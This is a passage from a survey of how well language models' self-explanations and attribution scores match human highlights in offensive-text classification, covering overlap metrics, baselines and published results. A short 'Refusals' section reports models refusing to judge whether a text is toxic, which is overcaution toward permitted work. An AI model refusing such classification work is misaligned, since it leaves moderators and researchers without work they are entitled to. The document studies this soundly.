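A model that samples its words at random can return a different list each time. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, averaged their results over three runs, while Fayyaz and colleagues switched sampling off so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Switching it off doesn't show whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the results.

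Researchers could also keep the share of runs in which each word appears in the model's rationale and compare it with the soft rationale from human annotators. Although the two look alike, the first reflects chance in a single model's output, while the second reflects differences between people.

#### Refusals

Offensive text can trigger a model's safety training even when the task is to detect it. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, when asked whether a text was toxic, replied that it could not generate toxic text. Attribution methods that rely on a language model can fail in the same way. Mihaila and colleagues tested one that paraphrases the text to see how the label changes. It failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 percent of the HateXplain posts, but it never failed on the film reviews. They think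 safety filters probably caused the failures.

A refusal is different from an empty list, which means the model found nothing to mark. Counting refusals as empty lists makes agreement look worse than it is. Leaving refusals out can make agreement look better than it is if the model refuses the most extreme posts, so refusals need a separate count.

### Two studies with opposite results

Two studies compared people's highlights with self-explanations, which are words the model gives when asked, and with attributions, which are calculated scores. Brandl and Eberle found that self-explanations resembled the highlights more than attributions did, while Fayyaz and colleagues usually found the reverse.

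#### Brandl and Eberle

Brandl and Eberle's paper compares models' self-explanations with people's highlights on film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and on English news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. It first appeared in 2024, and the latest version has a new title and uses newer models.

The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model classified a text, and the researchers asked for a rationale only if the label was right. They set a maximum number of words for the reviews but not for the news articles. The prompt for the news articles included the International Labour Organization's definition of the sign in question.

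Kappa on the English reviews was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It was lower for Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31), and for Gemma in Danish (0.33). On forced labour it depended heavily on the sign:

| Sign of forced labour | Kappa with people, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| Excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
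| Physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |

Words such as "hours" and "day" point to excessive overtime, but abuse of vulnerability has no such telltale words, and people mostly marked general ones such as "work" and "children". The articles are also much longer than the review sentences, at about 945 tokens against 21, so there are many more words to choose from.

Brandl and Eberle added a third task, checking claims about climate change, where kappa between the models and people was only 0.12 to 0.24. But the human annotators averaged 0.36 with each other, so the best model, Gemma, reached about two thirds of human agreement.

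Brandl and Eberle compared the kinds of words that people, self-explanations and LRP picked from the news articles. Very common words such as "the" made up 34 to 39 percent of the most influential words in people's highlights and 35 to 38 percent in self-explanations, but only 12 to 25 percent in LRP's selection. LRP often gave its highest scores to the hidden marker at the start of every input, to punctuation, or to details such as "Reuters". No annotator would highlight the hidden marker, though the model may need it to process the text.

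Self-explanations were at least as faithful as human highlights, and LRP was worse at finding the first few influential words. However, the test favoured the self-explanations over LRP, because Brandl and Eberle ordered the words from people and models by testing which removals had the largest effect, but used LRP's own ranking for its words. Removing the models' words in random order had a weaker effect.

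#### Fayyaz and colleagues

Fayyaz and colleagues used three datasets. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and in MedicalBios it is to identify a person's medical job from a short biography. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but calculated attributions only for the three open models.

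The table gives token F1 for the largest open model and GPT-4 Turbo. Token F1 combines the share of words selected by the model that people also marked with the share of words marked by people that the model also selected. Input×Gradient is an attribution method that multiplies a token's internal representation by the output's sensitivity to it. Every row uses the number of words people marked as the target length for the model's rationale.

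| Source of the highlight | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, self-explanation | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3, Input×Gradient | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, self-explanation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, Input×Gradient | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-explanation | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Words chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

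Across the three open models and three datasets, Input×Gradient did better than self-explanations in five of nine cases before fine-tuning (further training on the task) and in seven afterwards. After fine-tuning, attributions were also more faithful, since masking the words they selected changed the model's label more often.

GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations, however, matched human rationales better than any attribution from the open models on all three datasets. Attribution may therefore have an advantage only for small models from 2023 and 2024 that are poor at listing evidence when asked.

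#### What could explain the difference

The studies disagree less on tasks the models can already do. Before fine-tuning, the open models were close to chance on e-SNLI and FEVER but classified 83 to 90 percent of MedicalBios examples correctly. On MedicalBios, self-explanations beat every attribution method for all three models, which is closer to what Brandl and Eberle found. They also left out texts that a model had misclassified, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues kept every text and supplied the correct label, so their models often had to justify answers they wouldn't have given.

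Attribution still outperformed self-explanation on e-SNLI after fine-tuning had made the models much more accurate on that task, so accuracy doesn't explain everything. Fine-tuning taught the models to produce labels, not rationales. Input×Gradient measures the computation behind the label, so it can benefit directly when that computation improves. Self-explanations came from a separate prompt that the training didn't cover. The training may even have made that prompt harder to follow, which would fit Llama 3's fall from 0.43 to 0.30. Brandl and Eberle did no fine-tuning.

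The attribution methods also differed. In Brandl and Eberle's study, LRP could give its highest scores to the instructions and hidden markers. Fayyaz and colleagues took a fixed number of top-scoring words, apparently only from the passage, which would prevent this error.

The choice of score also matters, since kappa subtracts chance agreement and F1 doesn't. On FEVER, randomly chosen words got an F1 of 0.34, so Llama 3's 0.35 with Input×Gradient is barely better than chance. Self-explanations scored below chance, perhaps because people marked connected phrases, including words like "on", while the models listed key nouns.

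Neither study quite asked the model to explain its own label. Brandl and Eberle asked for words that "show evidence" for the answer, and Fayyaz and colleagues asked for the words most relevant to the task. A model can answer either question by finding good evidence in the text, even if that evidence didn't lead to its label. Randl and colleagues came closer by asking what had influenced the model's assessment, although a model could still answer by looking for good evidence.

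Neither study used offensive text. The results on film reviews may be a fair guide to open abuse, where a few loaded words convey most of the meaning, and abuse of vulnerability may be closer to implicit hate. If so, self-explanations should match human rationales fairly well on insults and slurs and much less well on posts like the one about the bikes.

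## Scoring the overlap between human and model highlights

Researchers use several common scores to measure how much a person's and a model's highlights overlap. These scores can give quite different impressions of the same pair of highlights. For example, suppose a 12-word post reads, "You people are parasites and should go back where you came from." A human reviewer marks four words, "people", "parasites", "go" and "back". A model marks six, "You", "people", "are", "parasites", "should" and "go". Three words appear in both sets.

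### Counting shared words

Between them the reviewer and the model marked seven different words, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3/7, or 0.43.

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that the reviewer also marked (3/6), and recall, the share of the reviewer's words that the model also marked (3/4):

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60

For a single post, IoU and F1 carry the same information, because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU). F1 is higher unless the overlap is perfect or zero. Precision and recall are worth reporting separately because they show whether the model marked too many words or too few. Here the model marked more extra words than it missed.

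Neither score depends on what the words mean. An unnecessary "are" lowers the model's score even though nobody would call it a different reason. If researchers ignored function words such as "you", "are" and "should", only "people", "parasites", "go", "back" and "came" would be left, and the IoU would rise from 0.43 to 0.75.

Low precision isn't always the model's mistake. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark by putting seven datasets with human rationales into one format. They note that annotators often marked enough evidence to support a label, but not all of the evidence. A model that also highlights the rest of the evidence loses precision.

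With more than one post, researchers can average the posts' F1 scores or pool the words from all posts and compute a single F1. Suppose the human and the model mark the same single word in a short post, while in a long post each marks 20 words and they share 5. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.63. Pooling the words gives 0.29, because the long post contains 20 of the 21 words each marked.

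### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa works for a person and a model as well as for two people. The reviewer and the model agree on 8 of the 12 words (three that both marked and five that neither marked), so observed agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement is (4/12 × 6/12) + (8/12 × 6/12), or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.33.

The correction for chance matters most for models that mark many words. A model that marked all 12 words would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 4/12, for an F1 of 0.50, not far below the real model's 0.60. But marking every word involves no judgment, and kappa would be 0. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 for this reason, and because F1 tends to rise with the share of words that people mark.

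Kappa can also mislead when a person marks the whole post. If the model marks 11 of the 12 words, F1 is 0.96 but kappa is 0, because any model's agreement with someone who marks everything equals the agreement expected by chance. If both mark everything, kappa is undefined. These cases would come up often in TRuST, because Atil and colleagues let annotators mark whole sentences.

Kappa also needs a fixed set of units to compare. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models mark things like translation errors and propaganda techniques. They rejected kappa because their annotators decided how many spans to mark and where each one began. Treating every word as a unit avoids this problem, but then separate marks on two adjacent words look the same as a single mark covering both.

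### The many meanings of "IoU-F1"

DeYoung and colleagues thought requiring identical highlights was too strict, so they borrowed a looser rule from computer vision. A model's span (an unbroken run of marked words) counts as a match if its IoU with any human span is above 0.5. They compute an F1 from these matches and call it IoU F1.

In the example, the model's spans are "You people are parasites" and "should go", and the reviewer's are "people", "parasites" and "go back". The best IoU is 1/4 for the model's first span and 1/3 for its second, so neither matches and the score is 0.

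Later papers use the same name for other calculations:

- Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, compare whole highlights and report the share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5. The example is a miss here too, at 0.43.
- *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) takes the best IoU for each span without any pass mark, then averages the results over 19 different highlight lengths.
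- *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) mentions a threshold of 0.5, but uses it to decide which words count as marked.
- Muscato and colleagues describe a 50 percent threshold in their main text, but their appendix defines IoU-F1 as 2·IoU/(1+IoU).

The appendix formula gives 0.60 for the example because, for a single post, it equals token F1. Muscato and colleagues report different values for IoU-F1 and token F1 in every row of their results, so they can't have applied the formula post by post. The same highlights can score 0 or 0.60 on "IoU-F1" depending on the version, so a paper that reports this metric has to state which version it used.

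Even "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" can give different results, because short highlights will often have an IoU of exactly 0.5, such as when a person marks two words and the model marks only one of them. Any threshold also throws away information, since a highlight with an IoU of 0.49 counts the same as one that missed every word.

Readers can sometimes tell from published figures that two scores were calculated differently. If researchers average IoU and token F1 over the same highlights, the average F1 can't be higher than 2·IoU/(1+IoU), where IoU is the average. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to rely on the words people had marked. They report an IoU of 0.38 and a token F1 of 0.60 for their best method on HateXplain, but that IoU allows an F1 of at most 0.55. They may have chosen the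 best highlight length separately for each score, or pooled the words from all posts for one score and averaged over posts for the other.

### Scoring graded attributions

Researchers can also compare attribution scores with a human highlight directly, without first turning the scores into marked words. Suppose the scores rank the words in the example in this order, from most to least influential: "parasites", "people", "You", "go", "are", "should", "back", then the other five. The top six are the words that the model marked.

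The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how near the top of such a list the human's words are. One common way to compute it is to go down the list, stop at each word the person marked, and note the precision so far:

| Human's word | Position in the list | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| "parasites" | 1 | 1/1 |
| "people" | 2 | 2/2 |
| "go" | 4 | 3/4 |
| "back" | 7 | 4/7 |

The average is 0.83, which looks much better than an IoU of 0.43 because AUPRC doesn't depend on how many words the model would have marked. If researchers cut the list after four words instead of six, the IoU would be 0.60 and the highlight would pass the 0.5 threshold.

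AUPRC doesn't require researchers to choose a cut-off, but the highlighted words a moderator sees depend on a cut-off. AUPRC also isn't meaningful for a self-explanation that lists words without ranking them.

When researchers do choose a cut-off, it can affect which method scores highest. Qureshi and colleagues tried keeping a fixed number of top words, from 3 to 25, and keeping every word above a set score. On a dataset in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, LIME had the highest IoU of four methods, 0.27, when the number of words was fixed. When they used a set score instead, LIME's IoU fell to 0.11, slightly behind two of the others. Jakobsen and colleagues based the number of words on the length of the text and the share of words that people usually marked, about 30 percent. That seems fairer than a fixed number when texts vary in length, though it still assumes that every text of the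 same length contains the same amount of evidence.

The AUPRC expected by chance depends heavily on the data. Random orderings of the 12 words in the example would average about 0.46. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random orderings for comparison. On short commonsense questions, a random ordering scored 0.594 and attention weights scored 0.606, which is almost no improvement. On medical articles thousands of words long, attention weights scored only 0.506, but this is a far better result because a random ordering scored 0.014.

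### How far the scores disagree

Muscato and colleagues checked whether the scores rise and fall together across different versions of their BERT classifiers, ten on HateXplain and nine on HateBRXplain. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean that two scores rise together in a perfect linear relation and 0 that they have no linear relation.

| Pair of scores | HateXplain | HateBRXplain |
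|---|---|---|
| IoU-F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Token F1 and AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IoU-F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |

On HateXplain, you could not predict which version had the best AUPRC from which had the best IoU-F1. Part of the difference may arise because IoU-F1 uses the words that most annotators marked, while AUPRC uses soft rationales, which record the share of annotators who marked each word.

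The correlation of 0.01 is based on only ten data points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Mixed definitions of IoU-F1 may also have affected it. One of the ten rows repeats, to the third decimal, figures that Mathew and colleagues published when they introduced HateXplain. That row has an IoU-F1 of 0.12 and a token F1 of 0.41, and a second row has a similar gap. The two scores are much closer together in the other eight rows. If the two rows with large gaps use the span-matching rule and the others don't, all ten shouldn't be in the same correlation. Without those two rows, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC rises to about 0.4, and the one between IoU-F1 and token F1 rises to 0.93.

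In Mathew and colleagues' own results, by contrast, token F1 and AUPRC are strongly correlated across the ten combinations of model and attribution method (0.95), but IoU F1 and token F1 are almost uncorrelated (about −0.05). For example, BERT's attention weights scored higher than those of an older type of network on token F1 (0.497 to 0.369) but lower on IoU F1 (0.130 to 0.167). This may be because BERT's attention found some of the right words in many posts but seldom covered more than half of a marked phrase.

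The scores therefore do disagree, but how much depends on the models and on how each paper defines IoU-F1. If one model outranks another on only one score, that is weak evidence that its rationales are more human-like.

### Which posts enter the average

A highlight score can cover only posts that both parties highlighted, and that leaves out a lot. When people and a model each decide whether a post is offensive, there are four possible outcomes:

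| | Model: offensive | Model: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **People: offensive** | Two highlights to compare | Human highlight only |
| **People: not offensive** | Model highlight only | No highlights |

Most studies score only the top left cell, where the person and the model both call the post offensive. This is reasonable, because we can't expect a person and a model that disagree about the label to give the same evidence, and datasets such as HateXplain have no human highlights for posts that most people found harmless. But the posts in this cell are the easy ones. An insinuation that the model missed falls in the top right cell, so it doesn't affect the score.

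Counting missed posts as zero can change which model scores higher. Suppose people call 100 posts offensive. Model A flags only the 70 most blatant and averages a token F1 of 0.70 on them. Model B flags 95, including many subtle ones, and averages 0.60. Model A has the higher average on flagged posts, but if each missed post counts as zero, Model A gets 0.49 and Model B gets 0.57.

Brandl and Eberle's results on forced labour involve this kind of selection. They averaged kappa over only the texts each model classified correctly, so each model's kappa covers a different set of articles. On abuse of vulnerability, the models' classification scores (F1 averaged over the "yes" and "no" classes) ranged from 0.25 for Gemma to 0.57 for Mistral. A difference in kappa between those two models could reflect which articles they got right as much as how they explained them.

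Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, and compared highlights only on texts that all six groups had labeled the same way. That left 209 of 480 product and service reviews, 152 of 263 film review sentences and 161 of 500 commonsense questions. The restriction makes sense for their purpose, which was to find out whether groups give different reasons for the same answer. In a study of offensive posts, it would remove most of the cases in which people's backgrounds affect what they find offensive.

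The safest practice is to report the score for the top left cell along with the number of posts in each of the four cells. Two models should also be compared on the posts both flagged, because otherwise one may score higher just by flagging fewer posts.

Posts need a separate score when people, the model or both highlighted nothing. If only one side highlighted anything, IoU and F1 are zero however much it marked, and if neither did, both are 0/0. For these posts, Kasner and colleagues use 1/(1+n), where n is the total number of spans marked. The score is 1 if neither side marked anything, 1/2 for one span and 1/3 for two. A model that highlights one word in a harmless post therefore scores higher than one that highlights five separate phrases.

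### Baselines

An F1 of 0.60 is hard to judge without knowing what much simpler methods would score. The table shows how several alternatives score on the "parasites" post against the same human reviewer.

| Highlight | IoU | Token F1 | IoU above 0.5? | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's six words | 0.43 | 0.60 | No | 0.33 |
| Six random words, on average | 0.26 | 0.40 | 3% of the time | 0 |
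| All 12 words | 0.33 | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| "parasites" only | 0.25 | 0.40 | No | 0.31 |

**Random words** should match the model's highlight in length, since longer highlights overlap more by chance. A large overlap on a single post can be due to chance. Six random words would include at least three of the reviewer's four about 27 percent of the time.

The all-words baseline marks every token in a post. HateXplain workers marked an average of about 5.5 of the 23.4 tokens in a post, so this baseline would get an F1 of roughly 0.38. Four of the ten token F1 scores that Mathew and colleagues published are within 0.02 of that. The baseline will score much higher on datasets like TRuST, where people often mark whole sentences.

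The last row of the table represents a program that looks up insults in a list and finds only "parasites". It gets almost the same kappa as the model. Such a list would do well on HateXplain, because Mathew and colleagues used lists of abusive terms to find the posts. The three content words that people marked most often as evidence of hate appear in 30 percent of the hateful posts, and the top three for offensive posts appear in 47 percent of the offensive posts. If a language model scores no higher than a list, its score shows only that it can recognize rude words.

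A second human's highlights give the human agreement level, which has to use the same score, posts and reference highlights as the model's result. DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority, and they report a recall of 0.99 for film reviews, which had two annotators. That figure is probably an artifact, because if a word needs both people's marks to count, each person has necessarily marked every word in the majority's highlight. Jakobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each group's highlight with one from another group chosen at random, and they repeated the draw 20 times to see how much the result varied.

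### Sampling error

An average over a few posts could have come out differently with other posts. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the posts' scores and n is the number of posts. With 200 posts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin is 1.96 × 0.3/14.1, or about 0.04 in either direction. An average F1 of 0.60 would then mean somewhere between 0.56 and 0.64. With 50 posts the margin doubles to 0.08, and halving it from 0.04 to 0.02 would take 800 posts.

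A standard deviation of 0.3 is realistic, if a little cautious. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between people on six datasets and found standard deviations of F1 from 0.13 to 0.32. Pass-or-fail scores vary more. If about half of the posts pass the 0.5 threshold, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the margin for 200 posts is 0.07. A pass-or-fail score therefore needs nearly three times as many posts for the same precision.

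To compare two models, researchers should subtract one model's score from the other's on each post and apply the formula to the differences. Some posts are hard for every model, and subtracting removes that shared variation. Suppose two models average 0.60 and 0.63 on the same 200 posts, each with a margin of 0.04. Their ranges overlap, so the gap looks like noise. But if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin for the 0.03 gap is 0.02, and the second model is ahead on posts like these.

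The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of posts. New annotators, a reworded prompt or another training run could move the average by more than 0.04, and the only way to find out is to repeat the comparison with those changes.

### Same reason, different words

Two people can object to the "parasites" post for the same reason, that it tells immigrants to leave, but highlight different words. If one marks "go back" and the other marks "where you came from", their IoU and F1 are 0 and their kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance.

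Jakobsen and colleagues describe a similar case from the commonsense questions. Annotators asked where you would find people standing in a line outside could agree on "bus depot" and still mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both. Each of these choices reasonably marks the same evidence.

Two people can also highlight the same words for different reasons. Both might mark only "parasites", one because the word is rude and the other because it describes a group of people as vermin. Every overlap score would be perfect, but the first person might not object to a politely worded post that made the same comparison.

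Gamma, another measure that Kasner and colleagues used, handles the first problem better than some scores do. It pairs up the two parties' spans and gives credit for spans that are close together even if they share no words. "Go back" and "where you came from" are next to each other, so gamma would count them as a near miss. But gamma measures distance in the text rather than similarity in meaning, so it would give two neighbouring phrases the same credit whether or not they make the same point.

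Researchers can reduce the problem by asking annotators to mark whole phrases, or by grouping words that belong to the same insult before scoring. If "go back where you came from" counted as one unit, the two people above would agree completely. Researchers should decide on the groups before seeing the model's highlights. Grouping doesn't help when the reason isn't in any particular words, as with much implicit hate. Researchers then have to ask people and models for written explanations, which have to be scored differently.

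## What comparisons of highlights in offensive text have found

Language models asked to list the offensive words in a post usually pick some of the words people marked, but seldom exactly the same set. Their token F1 against human highlights has mostly been between 0.35 and 0.65. Small models trained on human highlights can score higher. The prompted models in these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may also do better. But part of the gap comes from annotators' habits, which a model has no information about unless someone provides it.

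### How closely prompted models match people

Atil and colleagues gave models the toxic texts from TRuST's test set and asked for the toxic words. For comparison, they trained SpanBERT, a small model from 2020 designed to find stretches of text, on the students' highlights from the rest of the dataset. They also tried reasoning, both by telling models in some prompts to think step by step before answering and by including two versions of Llama retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

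| Model | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on the highlights | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B, retrained on R1 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
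| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Llama 8B, retrained on R1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

GPT-4o came closest to SpanBERT. It found more of the words the students had marked than SpanBERT did, but the students had marked only 55 percent of the words it chose. About two thirds of the words chosen by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B matched the students', but Claude missed more than half of the words the students had marked, and Llama missed nearly four fifths.

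SpanBERT had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of texts marked by the same students, so it could learn when they tended to mark one word and when they marked the whole sentence. The other models lacked this training. Adding one marked example to the prompt improved the Llama models, and two improved Claude, which suggests that part of their difficulty was with the students' marking convention rather than with recognising offence. Even with six examples, no prompted model did better than SpanBERT. But SpanBERT only predicted highlights in texts that people had already called toxic. Because it did not classify the texts itself, its highlights predict what people would mark and can't explain why a model reached a verdict.

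The effect of reasoning seems to depend too much on the model to justify a general rule. Reasoning raised recall in four of the six comparisons with the same model without reasoning or with its ordinary counterpart. Atil and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models mark more words but less precisely, which describes Claude and the two retrained Llamas. Llama 3.1 70B gained recall without losing precision when it used step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama lost recall.

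#### Hindi, Telugu and English

In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on tweets in Hindi and English and on YouTube comments in Telugu. Their annotators agreed closely after extra training, with a kappa above 0.8 in each language. The table gives token F1. Its last row is the score for marking every word, estimated from the average lengths of posts and highlights.

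| Source of the highlight | Hindi | Telugu | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| X-MuTeST (a small trained model's words plus Llama's) | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Every word in the post | about 0.30 | about 0.65 | about 0.33 |

Llama's 0.52 in Telugu is the highest score of any prompted model, but it may be the least impressive. The Telugu comments average 6.5 words, and people marked about 3 of those words, so marking every word would probably beat every method tested in Telugu. In Hindi and English, the prompted models beat that baseline by 0.06 to 0.13.

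Rehman and colleagues think the models did poorly in Telugu because a program made mistakes when converting the comments from the Latin alphabet. This is plausible even though the small models they trained were given the same flawed text, because those models had thousands of examples with which to adapt to it.

The Hindi results also show that a highlight score is a poor guide to how accurately a model labels posts. Llama 3.1 had the best token F1 of the three prompted models but labeled only 52 percent of the posts correctly. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset are harmless, so labeling every post harmless would have been more accurate. Llama's published scores imply that it flagged nearly all the hateful posts and roughly 70 percent of the harmless ones. If the highlight score covers only posts that people called hateful, as is usual, wrongly flagging harmless posts did not lower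 Llama's score.

#### A very high score for GPT-3.5

The highest reported agreement is for GPT-3.5, the oldest of these models. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked it to list rationales, derogatory language and swear words, and compared its output with the human highlights in HateXplain. After removing common words such as "the", they found an IoU of 0.60 and an "overlap similarity" of 99 percent.

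GPT-3.5's IoU with people is much higher than the IoU of about 0.35 between two human annotators on HateXplain, but the two figures aren't comparable. Common words were removed for GPT-3.5 but not for the human annotators, and removing them can raise IoU a lot, as in the "parasites" post.

The 99 percent is even harder to interpret. Overlap similarity is normally the number of shared words divided by the size of the smaller set, so a short list scores 100 percent if all its words appear in a much longer one. Nirmal and colleagues don't say whether they compared the lists post by post. If they did, 99 percent would mean that in nearly every post, one list contained all the words in the other. If they pooled the words from all posts first, a word would count as shared even if people and the model had marked it in different posts, and such a high score would be unsurprising. Until someone repeats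 the comparison post by post, the 99 percent is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 marked what people marked.

GPT-3.5 was much less reliable at deciding which posts were hateful. Given one example, it labeled 58 to 65 percent of posts correctly on four of five datasets. It reached 85 percent on the fifth, where labeling every post hateful would have been correct 84 percent of the time. Nirmal and colleagues therefore used it only to extract words for a separate classifier.

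### Whether offensive text is unusually hard

Kasner and colleagues found that models also agreed only moderately with people overall on tasks other than marking offensive text. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of marking: factual and stylistic errors in computer-written summaries, mistakes in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

Whether the models matched the level of human agreement depended on the task. On the summaries, which covered weather, phones and football, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowd workers. On propaganda, the best model, Claude, had a gamma of 0.16, compared with 0.31 between experts. The propaganda task is closer to moderation because it requires judging how a passage affects its readers. But it was also harder for reasons unrelated to that judgment,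 since the articles averaged 914 words and annotators had to choose among 18 techniques.

Kasner and colleagues also checked whether the models' marks were correct, regardless of whether they matched the human annotators' marks. They reviewed 216 model marks from the summaries and the propaganda articles, without seeing which model had made each one, and accepted about half as fully correct. They reviewed 108 human marks on the summaries in the same way and accepted 45 percent.

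Only 51 percent of the characters in the model marks they accepted overlapped with a human mark, and only 24 percent did if the category had to match as well. So an overlap score can penalize a model for correctly marking a passage that the annotators overlooked. This presumably happens with offensive text too, since annotators also miss words there. It is harder to check than in a weather summary, which can be compared with the data, because people can reasonably disagree about whether "real women" is an insult.

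Instructions also affected models differently from task to task. Thinking step by step made Llama 3.3 70B mark far less in the summaries, 0.8 passages per text instead of 2.4, because it identified errors and then dismissed them in its reasoning. On TRuST, Llama 3.1 70B marked more when it reasoned step by step. Detailed guidelines helped both models that Kasner and colleagues tested with them, so it makes sense to give a moderation model the annotators' full instructions before concluding that it disagrees with the annotators.

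### What people and models mark differently

The studies of offensive text mostly give examples of disagreements without counting how often each kind occurs. But the examples and scores point to several problems, not all of which mean that the model misunderstood the post.

Much of the disagreement in TRuST comes from the length of the highlights. The Llama 70B model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output marked 87 percent of the words the students had marked, but the students had not marked more than half of the words it chose. Most models, including SpanBERT, scored much higher when the students had marked an entire sentence than when they had picked out particular words.

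People often mark a whole sentence when no single word is to blame, which makes it easier for a model to get a high F1. If people mark all 12 words of a post, a model that marks any 6 of them has perfect precision and an F1 of 0.67. If people mark one word and the model marks that word plus five others, its F1 is 0.29. The higher score on whole sentences therefore does not prove that models understand insinuation better than insults.

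**Missed idioms** are a more serious kind of disagreement. Rehman and colleagues translate one Hindi comment as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The human annotator marked "dogs", "bark" and the phrase for feeling offended, which is a taunt built on the Hindi word for chilli. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large all marked "dogs" but missed the rest.

The person marked four Hindi words and the models one, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The models found the main insult, calling people dogs, which already explains the barking they left unmarked. Missing the taunt matters more, because if a commenter used it without mentioning dogs, a model that didn't recognise it would have nothing to mark. Rehman and colleagues attribute such misses to models failing to account for the social and cultural side of languages with few training resources. One comment can't establish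 how common the problem is, and the example doesn't include GPT-4o, which they used for the scores.

Models sometimes make a different kind of error by listing **group names** as though they were insults. In the examples from Nirmal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 listed "black" and "muslims" as derogatory language in a tweet that began "show me the black muslims", and "black people" and "white people" in another post. The request in the prompt for a list of derogatory language may have led the model to fill the list with whatever words were available.

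People mark group names too. All three annotators of the anti-immigration post shown earlier marked "islamic", and "black" is among the words the TRuST students marked most often. The annotators may have marked these words as the target of the attack rather than as the offensive part, but a highlight can't record that difference. A model that treats every mention of Muslims as suspicious can therefore score well on hateful posts. The fault would show up only on harmless posts that mention Muslims, and those usually have no human highlights to compare with.

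When hate is implicit, it is hard to say which words should be highlighted. One HateXplain post uses slurs about Black and gay men and then claims that this is why "aids figures so prominently" among Black people. Human annotators marked "aids figures" and "prominently", but GPT-3.5 did not. Nirmal and colleagues consider those words less relevant and suggest that leaving them out might even make the model's lists better for training. But the words are part of an accusation that a group spreads disease, which is arguably worse than the slurs. The human highlight therefore looks better here, even though the extra words are inoffensive on their own.

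A newer model might well recognise the Hindi taunt and the claim about AIDS. But it would still be unclear how many words to mark, or whether to include the target's name, unless the instructions specified this.

### Training models on human highlights

If models miss the words people mark, researchers can train them on human highlights. Most of this work uses small encoder models such as BERT, which classify text but don't write answers. The results may not apply to the large models behind chatbots.

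Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT to get the label right and to direct its attention to the words people had marked. The method, Supervised Rational Attention, uses the attention weights from a special marker that BERT relies on to classify the whole text. The model tries to minimise

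L = L_label + α · (1/n) · Σ (a_i − r_i)²

L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong label, n is the number of tokens, and a_i is the share of attention that token i receives. r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked the token and 0 otherwise. α controls how much the highlights matter and was 10 in the main experiments. The second penalty applies only to offensive or hateful posts that have human highlights.

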